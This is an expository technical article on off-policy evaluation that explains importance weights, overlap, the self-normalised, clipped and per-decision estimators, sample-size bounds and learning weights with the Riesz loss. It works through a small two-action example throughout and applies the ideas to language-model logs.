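# How reliable learned importance weights are for off-policy evaluation under distribution shift

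## Evaluating a policy from another policy's logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using data that a different rule produced. For example, a website may want to know whether a new way of choosing advertisements would earn more than its current one. Instead of trying the new way on real visitors, it can estimate the earnings from records of past visits. Most methods multiply each record by an importance weight, so that actions the new rule would take more often than the old one count for more, and actions it would take less often count for less. Analysts sometimes know the right weights exactly, but more often they have to estimate them with a statistical model or a learning procedure, and errors in the weights can then cause errors in the estimate of the new rule's performance. The reliability of that estimate depends heavily on distribution shift,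 which is any difference between the available data and the conditions of interest.

The same problem occurs in fields unrelated to websites. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in computational chemistry, where researchers simulate a molecule at one temperature to estimate its behaviour at another, and in climate science, where they compare the chance of a heat wave with and without warming.

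### Policies, logs and values

For a single decision, the usual formal setting is the contextual bandit, which Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, describe as a repeated round. A context *x* arrives, such as a visitor's location and browsing history. The decision maker picks an action *a*, such as an advertisement. An outcome *y* follows, often a number between 0 and 1, which much of the literature calls the reward. A policy is a rule for picking actions: π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that policy π takes action *a* in context *x*. The policy value is the average outcome that the policy would obtain in deployment,

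$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid x,a\,].$$

For a web portal that recommends news stories and counts clicks, this is the average probability of a click per visit.

The logging policy μ (called the "behaviour policy" in many papers) is the policy that produced the records, and the target policy π is the one whose value the analyst wants to estimate. The task is hard because each record holds the outcome of only one action. A website learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether she would have clicked on a different one. A hospital sees how a patient fared only on the treatment she received. When the target policy would have chosen a different action, the record doesn't contain that action's outcome. The plain average of the logged outcomes estimates the value of the logging policy rather than the target policy.

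The same notation applies to language models. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) treats the prompt as the context, the entire response as the action, and a human rater's score as the outcome, so the action set is every text the model could write. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024), the model produces a ranked list of responses and a person re-ranks them. The outcome is 1 if both put the same response first, so the policy value is the probability that they agree on the top response. For agents, meaning models that take a series of steps and observe the result of each, the record is a whole trajectory. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) allows the logging policy to be a mixture of model configurations and treats that mixture as unknown.

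In the classical applications, evaluators use logs because the alternative is to experiment on people. Dudík and colleagues call tests on real website users "very expensive and time-consuming", and in medicine ethical concerns push researchers towards observational data. With language models, anyone with access to the new model can run it on the old prompts for very little money, but Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that it is expensive to grade the text by expert judgement or by its effect on users. The logs are valuable for their human labels, which usually belong to responses from an earlier model. The evaluator of a language model therefore often has labelled responses from the logging policy and unlabelled responses from the target policy. A hospital has no equivalent of the unlabelled responses, which are useful for learning weights.

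### The reweighting identity

Write *q*(*x*, *a*) for the average outcome of action *a* in context *x*. Multiplying and dividing by the logging probability gives

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)$$

$$\phantom{V(\pi)}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[w(x,a)\,y\big],\qquad w(x,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}.$$

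The left side is the average outcome under the policy being evaluated, which was never deployed. The right side is an average under the logging policy, so the analyst can estimate it from the logs by multiplying each outcome by its weight *w* and taking the mean. If every outcome is 1, both sides equal 1, so the weights must average 1 under the logging policy.

A very small example, with one context and two actions, will do for most purposes.

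| Action | Logging probability | Target probability | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |

The logging policy takes action A 80% of the time, for a reward of 0, and action B 20% of the time, for a reward of 1, so the logged outcomes average 0.2. The target policy takes B 80% of the time, so its value is 0.8. Reweighting recovers this value from the logs by counting each logged A as a quarter of an observation and each logged B as four: 0.8 × 0.25 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 0.8.

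The weights depend only on the two policies, so the same weights can be used for clicks, revenue, complaints or any other recorded outcome. The derivation does assume unconfoundedness, which means that the logged outcomes of an action are typical of that action in that context. If a doctor chose treatments using information missing from the chart, the patients who got the drug differ from those who did not, and no ratio of recorded probabilities corrects for that difference.

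For a language model, the weight is the probability of the whole response under the target model divided by its probability under the logging model. Landesberg and Narayan describe computing it by running the logged response through both models and adding up the log-probabilities each assigns to the response's tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time), then subtracting the logging model's total from the target model's and exponentiating the result. Small differences per token compound over a long response. If the target model gives each token of a 100-token response 1.05 times the probability that the logging model did, the weight is about 130.

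### Overlap, and what a logged item is worth

Importance weights divide by μ(*a* | *x*), so it must not be zero. Overlap is the degree to which the logs contain the actions the target policy takes, and it can be absent or weak. Chen and colleagues distinguish these two cases. If the logging policy never takes an action that the target policy takes, the weight for that action is undefined, and more logs from the same policy will never supply the missing outcome. If the logging policy takes the action rarely, the weight is defined but large, and more data helps, though collecting enough may be impractical.

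Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming a minimum probability for each action. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) do this in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, requiring every action to have at least some fixed probability ε in every context, which caps the weights at 1/ε. Hines and Miles (2025) warn in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression* that overlap is a strong condition and unlikely to hold when the data have many dimensions. They add that a finite sample can lack overlap even where the underlying distributions have it. This could happen in the example if the logging policy took B once in a thousand times instead of once in five. The weight on B would then be 800, and a log of 1,000 items would have about a 37% chance of containing no B, making the estimate 0. With one B the estimate would be 0.8, which is right,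 and with two it would be 1.6, which is higher than any possible outcome.

The standard measure of thinness is the chi-square divergence, the variance of the true importance weight under the logging distribution. Since the weights average 1, it equals the mean squared weight minus 1. In the original example the mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so the chi-square divergence is 2.25. The divergence is 0 for identical policies and has no upper limit. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, bound the mean squared error of a weighted average by a multiple of the mean squared weight divided by the number of samples, so doubling the mean squared weight doubles the samples needed for the same guarantee.

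That relation suggests a handier number. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that a weighted sample is nominally worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\;\approx\;\frac{n}{1+\chi^2}.$$

In the example, 1,000 logged items have an effective sample size of about 1,000 / 3.25, or 308. If the logging policy had chosen A and B with equal probability, the weights would have been 0.4 and 1.6, the mean squared weight would have been 1.36, and the effective sample size would have been about 735. The formula gives a number between 1 and *n*. It gives *n* when all the weights are equal, and *k* when *k* items have equal weight and the rest have zero.

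The formula above gives only a nominal effective sample size because it approximates the original definition. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces that definition to a 1992 technical report by Kong, who used a ratio of variances to define the effective sample size as the number of draws from the target distribution that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted one. That ratio depends on the outcome being averaged. The approximation leaves the outcome out, which makes it easy to compute but limits its use as a test of the weights.

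### Three ways deployment can differ from the logs

So far only the policy has changed. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the classic case, called policy shift, and also considers the case where the contexts change too. The distinction matters because standard off-policy evaluation assumes that the logs and the deployment draw their contexts from the same distribution. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) says this assumption often fails. For example, a service with logs from its home market may be about to launch abroad, or a chatbot tested on programmers' questions may be released to schoolchildren.

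Under context shift, the ratio of action probabilities is multiplied by a second factor, the probability of the context in deployment divided by its probability in the logs. Suppose the users in the example are half regulars and half newcomers in the logs, and B gives an outcome of 1 for regulars and 0 for newcomers. The target policy is worth 0.4 with the logged mix of users. If deployment will be 90% regulars, its value is 0.72, and the weight on a regular who got B rises from 4 to 4 × 0.9/0.5 = 7.2. An analyst who omits the second factor will report 0.4, the value for the logged mix, even if the ratios of action probabilities are exact.

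Outcome shift, which many papers call concept drift, is a change in the outcome of the same action in the same context. Wang and colleagues give the examples of advertising, where customers' behaviour evolves while the population stays much the same, and product recommendation, where similar groups of people in developed and emerging markets want different features. For a language model, outcome shift would occur if raters started applying a stricter guideline to the same answers.

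These two shifts need different treatment. Contexts in the new environment are usually visible before any outcomes are, so the analyst can estimate how they have changed and correct for it. Outcome shift can't be detected from the logs or the new contexts. If the outcome of B in the two-action example falls from 1 to 0.5 after logging ends, the weights of 0.25 and 4 are still the correct ratios of action probabilities, and the estimate is still 0.8, but the true value is now 0.4. Only new outcome data or an assumption about how far outcomes can move will help. The two shifts can also occur together. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes changes in population and in outcomes as often unavoidable and unknown when a policy moves to a new environment.

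### Where the weights come from

Importance weights are best computed from known probabilities. If the system recorded the probability of each action as it took it, which Dudík and colleagues call "perfect logging", the analyst can divide the target policy's probability for that action by the recorded one. The weighted average of the rewards is then unbiased, as *Estimators*, a documentation page of the Open Bandit Pipeline software, notes, though its variance can be large when the policies differ a lot. A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, but many users reach the model through an interface that does not report these probabilities. Even when they are reported, the resulting weights can be inaccurate. Landesberg and Narayan tested a target policy that was a clone of the logging policy, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100% of the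 log, but the effective sample size was only 26%.

If the logs don't record the logging policy's probabilities, one can fit a model of that policy to the logs and divide the target policy's probabilities by the model's predictions. This gives a plug-in weight, a ratio in which at least one of the two probabilities is estimated by a model. Hines and Miles stress that dividing by a probability near zero magnifies small errors in its estimate. For example, if the target policy always chooses a given action and the logging policy chooses it with probability 0.50, an estimate of 0.51 changes the weight from 2 to 1.96. If the logging probability is 0.02, an estimate of 0.01 is off by the same amount but changes the weight from 50 to 100.

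Plug-in weights can be more accurate than the true ones. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the logging policy from the same data used for the evaluation often gives a lower error than using the true probabilities. The two-action example shows why. If, by chance, B came up 180 times in 1,000 rather than the expected 200, the true weight of 4 gives an estimate of 0.18 × 4 = 0.72. The plug-in weight is 0.8/0.18, about 4.44, and gives exactly 0.8, because the estimated probability corrects for the chance shortfall in B. This works because there are only two actions and plenty of data on both. When every record has a different text as its action, there are no frequencies to count.

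Learned weights avoid the division by fitting the function *w*(*x*, *a*) directly to samples, without modelling either density. This is possible because the reweighting identity holds for any function *f* in place of the outcome, so the logged average of *w* × *f* must equal the average of *f* under the target policy. If *f* is 1 for action B and 0 for action A, the logged average is 0.2 × *w*(B) and the target average is 0.8, so *w*(B) must be 4. Mathematicians call a function with this property a Riesz representer, and Bruns-Smith (2026), in *Two Approaches to Direct Estimation of Riesz Representers*, observes that every density ratio is the Riesz representer for a mean under the target distribution. The Riesz loss turns this property into an objective that a computer can minimise.

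Learning the weights is attractive partly because it is convenient. *RieszBoost* (2025) points out that the plug-in route requires deriving a formula for the weight first, and that for some treatments that are continuous or unfold over time, evaluating the formula takes a numerical integration for each observation. Learning instead requires examples of what the target policy does. If the contexts have not changed, these are easy to make by drawing an action from the target policy for each logged context or, for a language model, generating a response to each logged prompt, and no outcomes are needed. But a fitted function returns a number for every pair of context and action, including pairs the logging policy never produced, for which no true weight exists.

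## Importance sampling with known action probabilities

When a system records the probability of each action as it takes it, the analyst can compute the importance weights exactly instead of learning them. The resulting method, importance sampling, has several versions, and *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) compares some of the main ones for evaluating policies. Learned weights are useful only if they give better estimates than these methods or work where these methods can't.

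### The plain estimator

Plain importance sampling applies the reweighting identity directly to the log:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,y_i.$$

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many hypothetical logs equals the policy value. This is because the μ in each weight cancels the probability that the action entered the log. Unbiasedness requires the recorded μ to be the probability that the system actually used. It also requires overlap, though *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses a slightly weaker condition that allows the logs to lack items whose outcome is zero, since those items would add nothing to the sum. An evaluator can seldom rely on this weaker condition, because nobody knows the outcome of an action that the system never took.

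An unbiased estimate can still land far from the truth. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{IS}})=\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2y^2\big]-V(\pi)^2\Big).$$

The first term of the variance contains the squared weights. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, this term can't exceed the mean squared weight, and it equals it when every outcome is 1. In the two-action example, where B has weight 4 and outcome 1, the first term is 0.2 × 4² = 3.2 and the variance is (3.2 − 0.64)/*n* = 2.56/*n*. A log of 1,000 items therefore gives a standard deviation of 0.051 around the true value of 0.8. Deploying the target policy for 1,000 rounds would give a standard deviation of 0.013, so the log estimates the value about as precisely as 63 rounds of deployment, far fewer than its nominal effective sample size of 308.

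The variance also depends on the outcomes. If the analyst counts failures instead of successes, A has outcome 1 and B has outcome 0, the target policy's failure rate is 0.2, and the variance is (0.8 × 0.25² − 0.2²)/*n* = 0.01/*n*. The standard deviation is 16 times smaller, even though the question, the logs and the weights are the same, because the large weights now multiply zeros.

In general, no estimator can avoid the dependence on squared weights. In *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild*, a talk on joint work with Agarwal and Dudík, Wang considers the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve when the contexts are rich and the analyst assumes only bounds on the mean and variance of the outcomes. That error is proportional to the mean of the squared weight times the squared size and noise of the outcomes, divided by *n*. Plain importance sampling matches it up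 to a constant factor. The bound also applies to estimators with learned weights, so they can improve on it only where the outcomes have some structure to exploit, such as varying smoothly with the context.

### Dividing by the total weight

The true weights average 1, but the weights in a particular log usually don't. The self-normalised estimator corrects for this by dividing by the total weight instead of by *n*:

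$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Precup and colleagues call this estimator weighted importance sampling, and *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) proposed it for training policies on logged feedback. It is biased, but the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of logged items. With a single item, the weight cancels and the estimate is the logged outcome. In the two-action example, that outcome averages 0.2, which is the value of the logging policy, not the target policy. The average estimate rises to 0.70 with 10 items, 0.794 with 100, and 0.799 with 1,000.

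In exchange, the estimate can never leave the range of the outcomes, because it is a weighted average of them. When the logging policy in the example chose B once in a thousand times, a log with two Bs gave a plain estimate of 1.6, which is impossible. The self-normalised estimate is 0.89. A log with no B still gives 0, because division can't supply the missing outcome. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, add a second property that plain importance sampling also lacks, which they call stability. It means that once the contexts and actions are fixed, noise in the outcomes can't make the estimate more variable than a single outcome would be.

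Self-normalising usually lowers the variance as well. For large logs the variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{SN}})\approx\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2\,(y-V(\pi))^2\big],$$

which is 0.16/*n* in the example, against 2.56/*n* for the plain estimator. The formula measures outcomes from the policy value instead of from zero, so it no longer matters whether the analyst counts successes or failures.

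An analyst can also choose the reference point directly by subtracting a constant β from every outcome, taking the weighted mean, and adding β back. The result is unbiased for any β fixed in advance, because the weights average 1. Counting failures is equivalent to setting β = 1. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that in large logs self-normalising is equivalent to setting β to the policy value, which is generally not the best choice. The best β is the covariance of *w* and *wy* divided by the variance of *w*. In the example it is 1.07, which reduces the variance to zero, but only because there are just two actions with fixed outcomes. Estimating β from the same log reintroduces a bias of order 1/*n*, which splitting the log removes. Jeunen still considers self-normalising a convenient default for very small logs. Doubly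 robust estimators extend this method by letting the reference point vary with the context and the action.

### Clipping

Since a few large weights cause most of the variance, many analysts cap them at some limit *M*:

$$\hat V_{\text{clip}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(w_i,M)\,y_i.$$

With *M* = 2 in the two-action example, the weight on A stays at 0.25 and the weight on B falls from 4 to 2. The variance drops from 2.56/*n* to 0.64/*n*, but the average estimate becomes 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4, half the true value. This bias does not depend on *n*, so more data will not reduce it. The clipped estimator has a lower mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) than the plain one only when the log has fewer than 12 items.

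| Estimator, with 1,000 logged items | Average estimate (truth 0.8) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.800 | 0.051 |
| Self-normalised | 0.799 | 0.013 |
| Plain with β = 1 | 0.800 | 0.003 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| Clipped at 2, then self-normalised | 0.666 | 0.018 |

When outcomes can't be negative, clipping makes the estimate too low on average, by the mean of (*w* − *M*) × *y* over the items above the limit. The target policy favours these items much more than the logging policy did, so an analyst who clips while comparing several candidate policies will tend to prefer the ones that resemble the logging policy. Clipping also gives less protection than self-normalising because, as Kallus and Uehara point out, it bounds the estimate but does not make it stable.

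Other versions treat large weights differently. Trimming, which Wang also discusses, drops every item above the limit, so at a limit of 2 the example loses all its Bs and the estimate is 0. The software documentation *Estimators* includes a smooth alternative, intended for doubly robust estimators, that replaces *w* with λ*w*/(*w*² + λ). With λ = 16, a weight of 4 becomes 2, but a weight of 800 becomes 0.02, so the most extreme items have almost no effect. Wang's own method, SWITCH, uses an outcome model for actions above the limit and importance sampling for the rest. Its accuracy therefore depends on the model where there is the least logged data. If the model predicts 0.5 for action B, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, no better than clipping.

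### Weights over a sequence

For a sequence of decisions, the weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its steps, because the environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. If the steps are independent and alike, the mean squared weight multiplies too. Chen and colleagues write this as

$$1+\chi^2_T=(1+\chi^2_1)^T,$$

where *T* is the number of steps. One decision in the two-action example has a mean squared weight of 3.25. Ten such decisions in a row have 3.25¹⁰, or about 131,000, and a log of a million trajectories has a nominal effective sample size of about eight.

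The target policy picks B at least eight times out of ten in 68% of its trajectories, but the logging policy does so in only about 1 in 13,000. A log of 1,000 trajectories therefore has a 92% chance of containing no such trajectories, and its average weight will usually be far below 1. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves a general version of this for processes that settle into a long-run pattern. As the sequence grows, the weight of a logged trajectory tends to zero with probability one, while its mean stays at 1 because the exceptions become larger as they become rarer. The paper also shows that, under some further conditions, the variance of the plain estimator grows at least exponentially with the number of steps.

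When outcomes arrive along the way, some of this variance is avoidable. A decision at step 9 can't affect an outcome at step 3, so the per-decision estimator of Precup and colleagues gives each outcome only the weights up to its own step. Without discounting of later outcomes, it is

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{s=1}^{t}w_{i,s}\Big)\,y_{i,t}.$$

The per-decision estimator remains unbiased because the later weights it omits average 1 regardless of what came before. The mean squared weight on the first step's outcome falls from 131,000 to 3.25, but it stays at 131,000 for the tenth step's outcome, so the overall reduction is large only if later outcomes count for little. Liu and colleagues confirm that the per-decision variance also grows exponentially when outcomes do not shrink over time and discounting is slight.

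The per-decision estimator can do worse than the plain one. Kallus and Uehara state that its error is always smaller, but their argument holds only for individual steps. Liu and colleagues show that it fails for the sum over steps, because the weighted outcomes of different steps are correlated. In one of their two-step examples, the variance is 0.12 for the plain estimator and 0.24 for the per-decision one; in another, it is 0.54 and 0.45, respectively.

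Precup and colleagues' experiment uses the same step weights as the running example. They built 100 random environments, each with 100 states and two actions, and evaluated a policy that took the first action 80% of the time. The logs came from a policy that took that action 20% of the time or, in a second test, from a 50–50 policy. Over as many as 1,000 episodes, plain importance sampling was slow and erratic, and self-normalising helped a lot. The per-decision estimator did fairly well with the 50–50 logs but poorly with the 20% logs, and no version of importance sampling was best in every case.

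When a language model's response receives one score at the end, the per-decision estimator has no advantage over ordinary importance sampling, because both weight the score by the product of all the tokens' probability ratios. If the chi-square divergence is 0.01 at every token and the tokens are independent, the mean squared weight is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000.

Researchers who train language models on their own earlier outputs face the same product of ratios. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes two common shortcuts. One uses only the current token's ratio, which ignores how the text reached that point, and the other takes the geometric mean of all the ratios. Both give biased corrections. *VESPO* (2026) explains that the geometric mean gives a long and a short response the same weight if their tokens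 have the same ratios. Doubling the length of the earlier 100-token response, with its ratio of 1.05 per token, raises the true weight from about 130 to about 17,000 but leaves the geometric mean at 1.05. This bias may be acceptable in training if the model still improves, but in evaluation the weighted average is the reported result, so the bias directly affects it.

Response length also affects clipping. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that training systems routinely clip, truncate or mask extreme weights despite the resulting bias. Zhang and colleagues observe that, if token ratios are independent, the variance of the logarithm of the running product grows in proportion to the token's position, so a fixed limit often clips the product at late tokens but rarely at early ones. They widen the limits with the square root of the position. If an evaluator clips whole-response weights at a fixed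 limit, the distortion will probably be largest for the longest responses.

### How large a log has to be

The mean squared weight gives a sample size that is sufficient, but it can be far more than the problem needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a sharper answer in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the logging distribution, which is the average logarithm of the importance weight over what the target policy does:

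$$D(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log w\big].$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) prove that a sample of roughly exp(*D*) is both necessary and sufficient for accurate importance sampling, where *D* is the KL divergence of the target policy from the logging policy. Because weights average 1 under the logging policy, on average at most one logged item in *k* can have a weight of *k* or more, so a log of *n* items will rarely contain weights much above *n*. But most items chosen under the target policy have weights around exp(*D*), so until *n* reaches that size, the log mostly misses them.

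In the two-action example, *D* is 0.8 × log 4 + 0.2 × log 0.25 = 0.83. The divergence adds up over independent steps, so it is 8.3 for ten steps. The required sample is then about 4,100 trajectories based on the divergence, compared with 131,000 based on the mean squared weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis make the same comparison for coin flips. For 100 flips of a fair coin, reweighted to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, their formulas give about 3,700 samples based on the divergence and 2.8 million based on the variance.

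The two rules use different standards of accuracy. The mean squared weight controls the mean squared error, which a very large overestimate can greatly increase even if it is very rare. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that this error can be infinite while the average absolute error is moderate. Chatterjee and Diaconis require only that the estimate be close to the truth with high probability.

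Their result assumes that the logarithm of the weight varies little under the target policy compared with its average, *D*. If *s* is its typical fluctuation, the required sample size is between exp(*D* − *s*) and exp(*D* + *s*), up to a constant multiplying *s*. For ten steps of the example, *s* is 3.5, a factor of 33 in each direction, so the figure of 4,100 could be anything from about 120 to 137,000. For 100 steps, the fluctuation is smaller relative to *D*, but the required sample size is around 10³⁶. The theorem also concerns the worst-case outcome function, so a particular outcome may need less data.

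Self-normalising the weights doesn't remove the need for a large enough log. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct an outcome that equals 1 on items with unusually low weights and 0 elsewhere. Its true value under the target policy is close to 0, but a log that is too small will almost always contain only 1s, and the self-normalised estimate is then exactly 1. Because every logged outcome is the same, the analyst has no hint that the estimate is wrong.

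Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, resolve the uncertainty about the range in between for problems where the outcome is whether a rare event occurs. They show that, over a series of increasingly hard problems, the estimate divided by the true probability converges to 1 if and only if the weight of an item drawn from the target, restricted to the event, becomes negligible compared with *n*. This result needs no assumption about concentration. For a single decision with known probabilities, an analyst can run a similar check before collecting any outcomes by drawing actions from the target policy in the logged contexts and comparing their weights with *n*.

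### When the probabilities are missing

All of this assumes that the analyst knows μ. Precup and colleagues warned that their importance-sampling methods need a logging policy that is known, depends only on the current state and is given as explicit action probabilities, and that a complex agent's policy may meet none of these conditions. Their alternative, tree backup, uses the target policy's probabilities and running estimates of each action's value instead of μ. It had the lowest error in their experiment in the medium and long run. But it kept a table with an entry for every state-action pair and needed logs that keep returning to each pair, which logs of free text don't do.

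Wang lists missing logging probabilities among the main practical obstacles in advertising and recommendation. They can be missing even when the system randomised its actions. He also mentions one-off promotions and staff who overrule the system. In those cases, any logged probability is not the one with which the action was chosen, and unconfoundedness may fail too.

Logs that mix several policies cause a milder problem as long as the records are complete. Suppose half the items in the example came from the original logging policy, which takes B with probability 0.2, and half from another that takes it with probability 0.6. The analyst can weight each item by its own policy, or treat the whole log as coming from one policy that takes B with probability 0.4. Both methods are unbiased, but the pooled weights are less extreme, with a mean squared weight of 1.67 compared with 2.21. The analyst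 can use neither method if nobody recorded the policies or their shares. *VESPO* notes that training logs for language models often come from earlier checkpoints of the model or from a different inference engine. Those versions may no longer be available to compute the probability of the logged text.

The importance weight also can't be calculated when an interface hides a language model's probabilities. For a sequence, the weight is a product over steps, so a single missing probability makes it impossible to compute. Under context shift, the weight includes a second factor, the ratio of context densities, which no system records even if it logs its own actions carefully.

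## Learning weights directly with the Riesz loss and its relatives

Even when nobody recorded the logging probabilities, an analyst can estimate the importance weights by comparing the logged actions with actions drawn from the target policy in the same contexts. The usual method is to fit the weight function that minimises the Riesz loss. The true weight function minimises this loss, and the analyst can estimate the loss without knowing the true weights.

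### Why a policy value has a weight function

For any function *f* of context and action, let

$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,f(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]$$

be its average under the target policy. If *f* is *q*, the average outcome of each action in each context, then *L*(*f*) is the policy value. Doubling every outcome doubles the value, and the value of two outcomes added together, such as sales and delivery fees, is the sum of their separate values. A rule with these properties is called a linear functional.

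By the Riesz representation theorem, a linear functional that is also continuous equals a weighted average over the logs, *L*(*f*) = 𝔼<sub>μ</sub>[*w* *f*], for exactly one weight function *w*. Continuity means that some constant *K* satisfies

$$|L(f)|\le K\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[f^2]}\quad\text{for every } f,$$

so a function that is close to zero throughout the logs must also have a target average close to zero. As Newey, Quintas-Martinez and Syrgkanis (2021), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning via Neural Nets for Generalized Linear Regression*, note, a weight function with a finite mean square exists exactly when this condition holds.

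In the two-action example, the smallest such *K* is the square root of the mean squared weight, √3.25 or about 1.80. If the target policy also took a third action that the logging policy never takes, no *K* would work and there would be no weight function. The function that is 1 for that action and 0 for the others would have a mean square of zero in the logs but a positive average under the target policy. Continuity is therefore a form of overlap that requires the chi-square divergence to be finite.

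### From squared error to the Riesz loss

Let *g*(*x*, *a*) be a candidate for the weight function. Its mean squared error over the logs is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(g-w)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,g]+\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2].$$

The last term doesn't depend on *g*, so dropping it leaves the best *g* unchanged. The middle term contains the unknown *w*, but by the reweighting identity it equals the average of *g* under the target policy, 𝔼<sub>π</sub>[*g*]. The result is the Riesz loss:

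$$R(g)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g].$$

The analyst can estimate the first term from the logged actions and the second from actions drawn from the target policy. The dropped term is 1 + χ², so the lowest possible loss is −(1 + χ²), and a candidate's loss exceeds this minimum by its mean squared error.

For the two-action example, write *g*(A) = *a* and *g*(B) = *b*. The loss is

$$R=0.8a^2+0.2b^2-2(0.2a+0.8b).$$

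Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives 1.6*a* = 0.4, so *a* = 0.25. Doing the same for *b* gives 0.4*b* = 1.6, so *b* = 4. These are the true weights, and their loss is −3.25. If every item has a weight of 1, the loss is −1, which is 2.25 above the minimum. This difference equals the chi-square divergence, because the divergence is the mean squared distance of the true weights from 1.

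The loss for ordinary regression has almost the same form as the Riesz loss. Least squares predicts *y* by minimising the average of *f*² − 2*fy*, which is the squared error without the *y*² term that doesn't depend on *f*. Hines and Miles use this to show that outcome regression is a case of learning a Riesz representer. Learning importance weights differs only in the second term, which averages *g* over target-policy actions instead of multiplying it by a recorded outcome.

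On a real log, the analyst replaces both averages with sample averages. In the earlier log with 180 Bs instead of the expected 200, if the analyst uses the known target probabilities, the loss for B is smallest at a weight of 4.44, the same as the plug-in weight. The two methods give different weights when there are too many contexts and actions to count, because the analyst must then restrict *g* to some family of functions.

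### Linear features and balance

The simplest family is a weighted sum of features, *g*(*x*, *a*) = θᵀφ(*x*, *a*), where φ is a list of numbers describing the context and action and θ is a list of coefficients. The sample loss is then θᵀ*H*θ − 2θᵀ*h*, with

$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi(x_i,a_i)\,\varphi(x_i,a_i)^{\top},\qquad h=\text{average of }\varphi\text{ over target actions}.$$

If *H* is invertible, the minimum is at

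$$\hat\theta=H^{-1}h.$$

Multiplying both sides by *H* gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat g(x_i,a_i)\,\varphi(x_i,a_i)=h.$$

After weighting, the average of every feature in the log equals its average under the target policy. This is called feature balance, or covariate balance in causal inference.

For example, suppose that a language model's logged responses average 100 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50, and that the target model's responses average 150. With a constant and the length as features, the fitted weight is

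$$\hat g=1+0.02\times(\text{length}-100).$$

A 200-token response gets a weight of 3, and a 50-token response gets 0. The weighted log has an average length of 150, and the mean squared weight is only 2, however extreme the true weights are. If the average score depends linearly on length, the estimate's only error is sampling noise, even though the individual weights may be far from the true products of token ratios. If the target model is also more accurate at every length, and raters reward accuracy, the estimate will not include that improvement. Using a small set of features reduces the variance by assuming that the outcome has a simple structure.

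Some weights in this example are also negative. A 20-token response gets −0.6, but a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. The weights also don't balance anything the features leave out. If the only feature in the two-action example is an indicator for B, the fitted weights are 4 for B and 0 for A. They give the right success rate of 0.8, but a failure rate of 0 instead of 0.2. Adding a constant feature fixes this because it forces the weights to average 1.

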